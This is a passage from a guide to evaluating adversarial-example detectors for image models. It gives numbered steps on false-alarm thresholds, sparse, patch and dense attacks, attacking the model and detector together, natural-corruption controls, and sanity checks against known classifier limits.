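2. **Fix the false-alarm rate.** Set the threshold on one set of clean inputs and measure the rate on another. With 10,000 clean images and a true rate of 1%, the count will usually be between 80 and 120, so the estimate is reasonably precise. Report the detection rate at this threshold, with the AUROC as an addition at most. For a batch detector, also report how detection changes with the share of attacked inputs.

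3. **Use sparse, patch and dense attacks.** For a 224 by 224 image, reasonable choices are 20 altered pixels, one patch covering 2% of the picture, and shifts of 4/255 and 8/255 at every value. Report each separately, because good results on one say little about the others. If the detector uses a dictionary, include errors that lie in its range.

4. **Attack the combined system.** Count an attack as successful only if the perception model errs and the detector raises no alarm. Suppose the system labels and accepts 930 of 1,000 clean images correctly. An ordinary attack might fool the model on 900 of them, with the detector flagging 880, which would suggest that the system withstands attacks on 910 images. If an attack on both parts at once finds an accepted, mislabelled version of 400 images, the correct figure is 530.

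5. **Report the drop.** Run each attack with and without knowledge of the detector, under the same limits. Then take the best attack for each image, including the ordinary ones, so that a badly tuned detector-aware attack can't make the system look stronger.

6. **Check that the attacks work.** Success should not fall when the attacker gets more steps or a larger limit, and it should approach 100% when the limit is large enough to replace the whole image. If it doesn't, the search is failing and the result says little about the detector.

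7. **Include natural corruptions as controls.** Run the detector on blur, fog, noise, changes of brightness and JPEG compression, and on harmless stickers and posters if it looks for patches. Report the share flagged for each. A detector that flags nearly all foggy pictures may be a good warning of poor visibility, but an operator should not treat its alarms as evidence of an attack.

8. **Compare the claim with known classifiers.** Use Tramèr's reduction to work out the classification accuracy that the result implies at half the distance. If it is far above anything that researchers have achieved, look for a stronger attack before believing the result.
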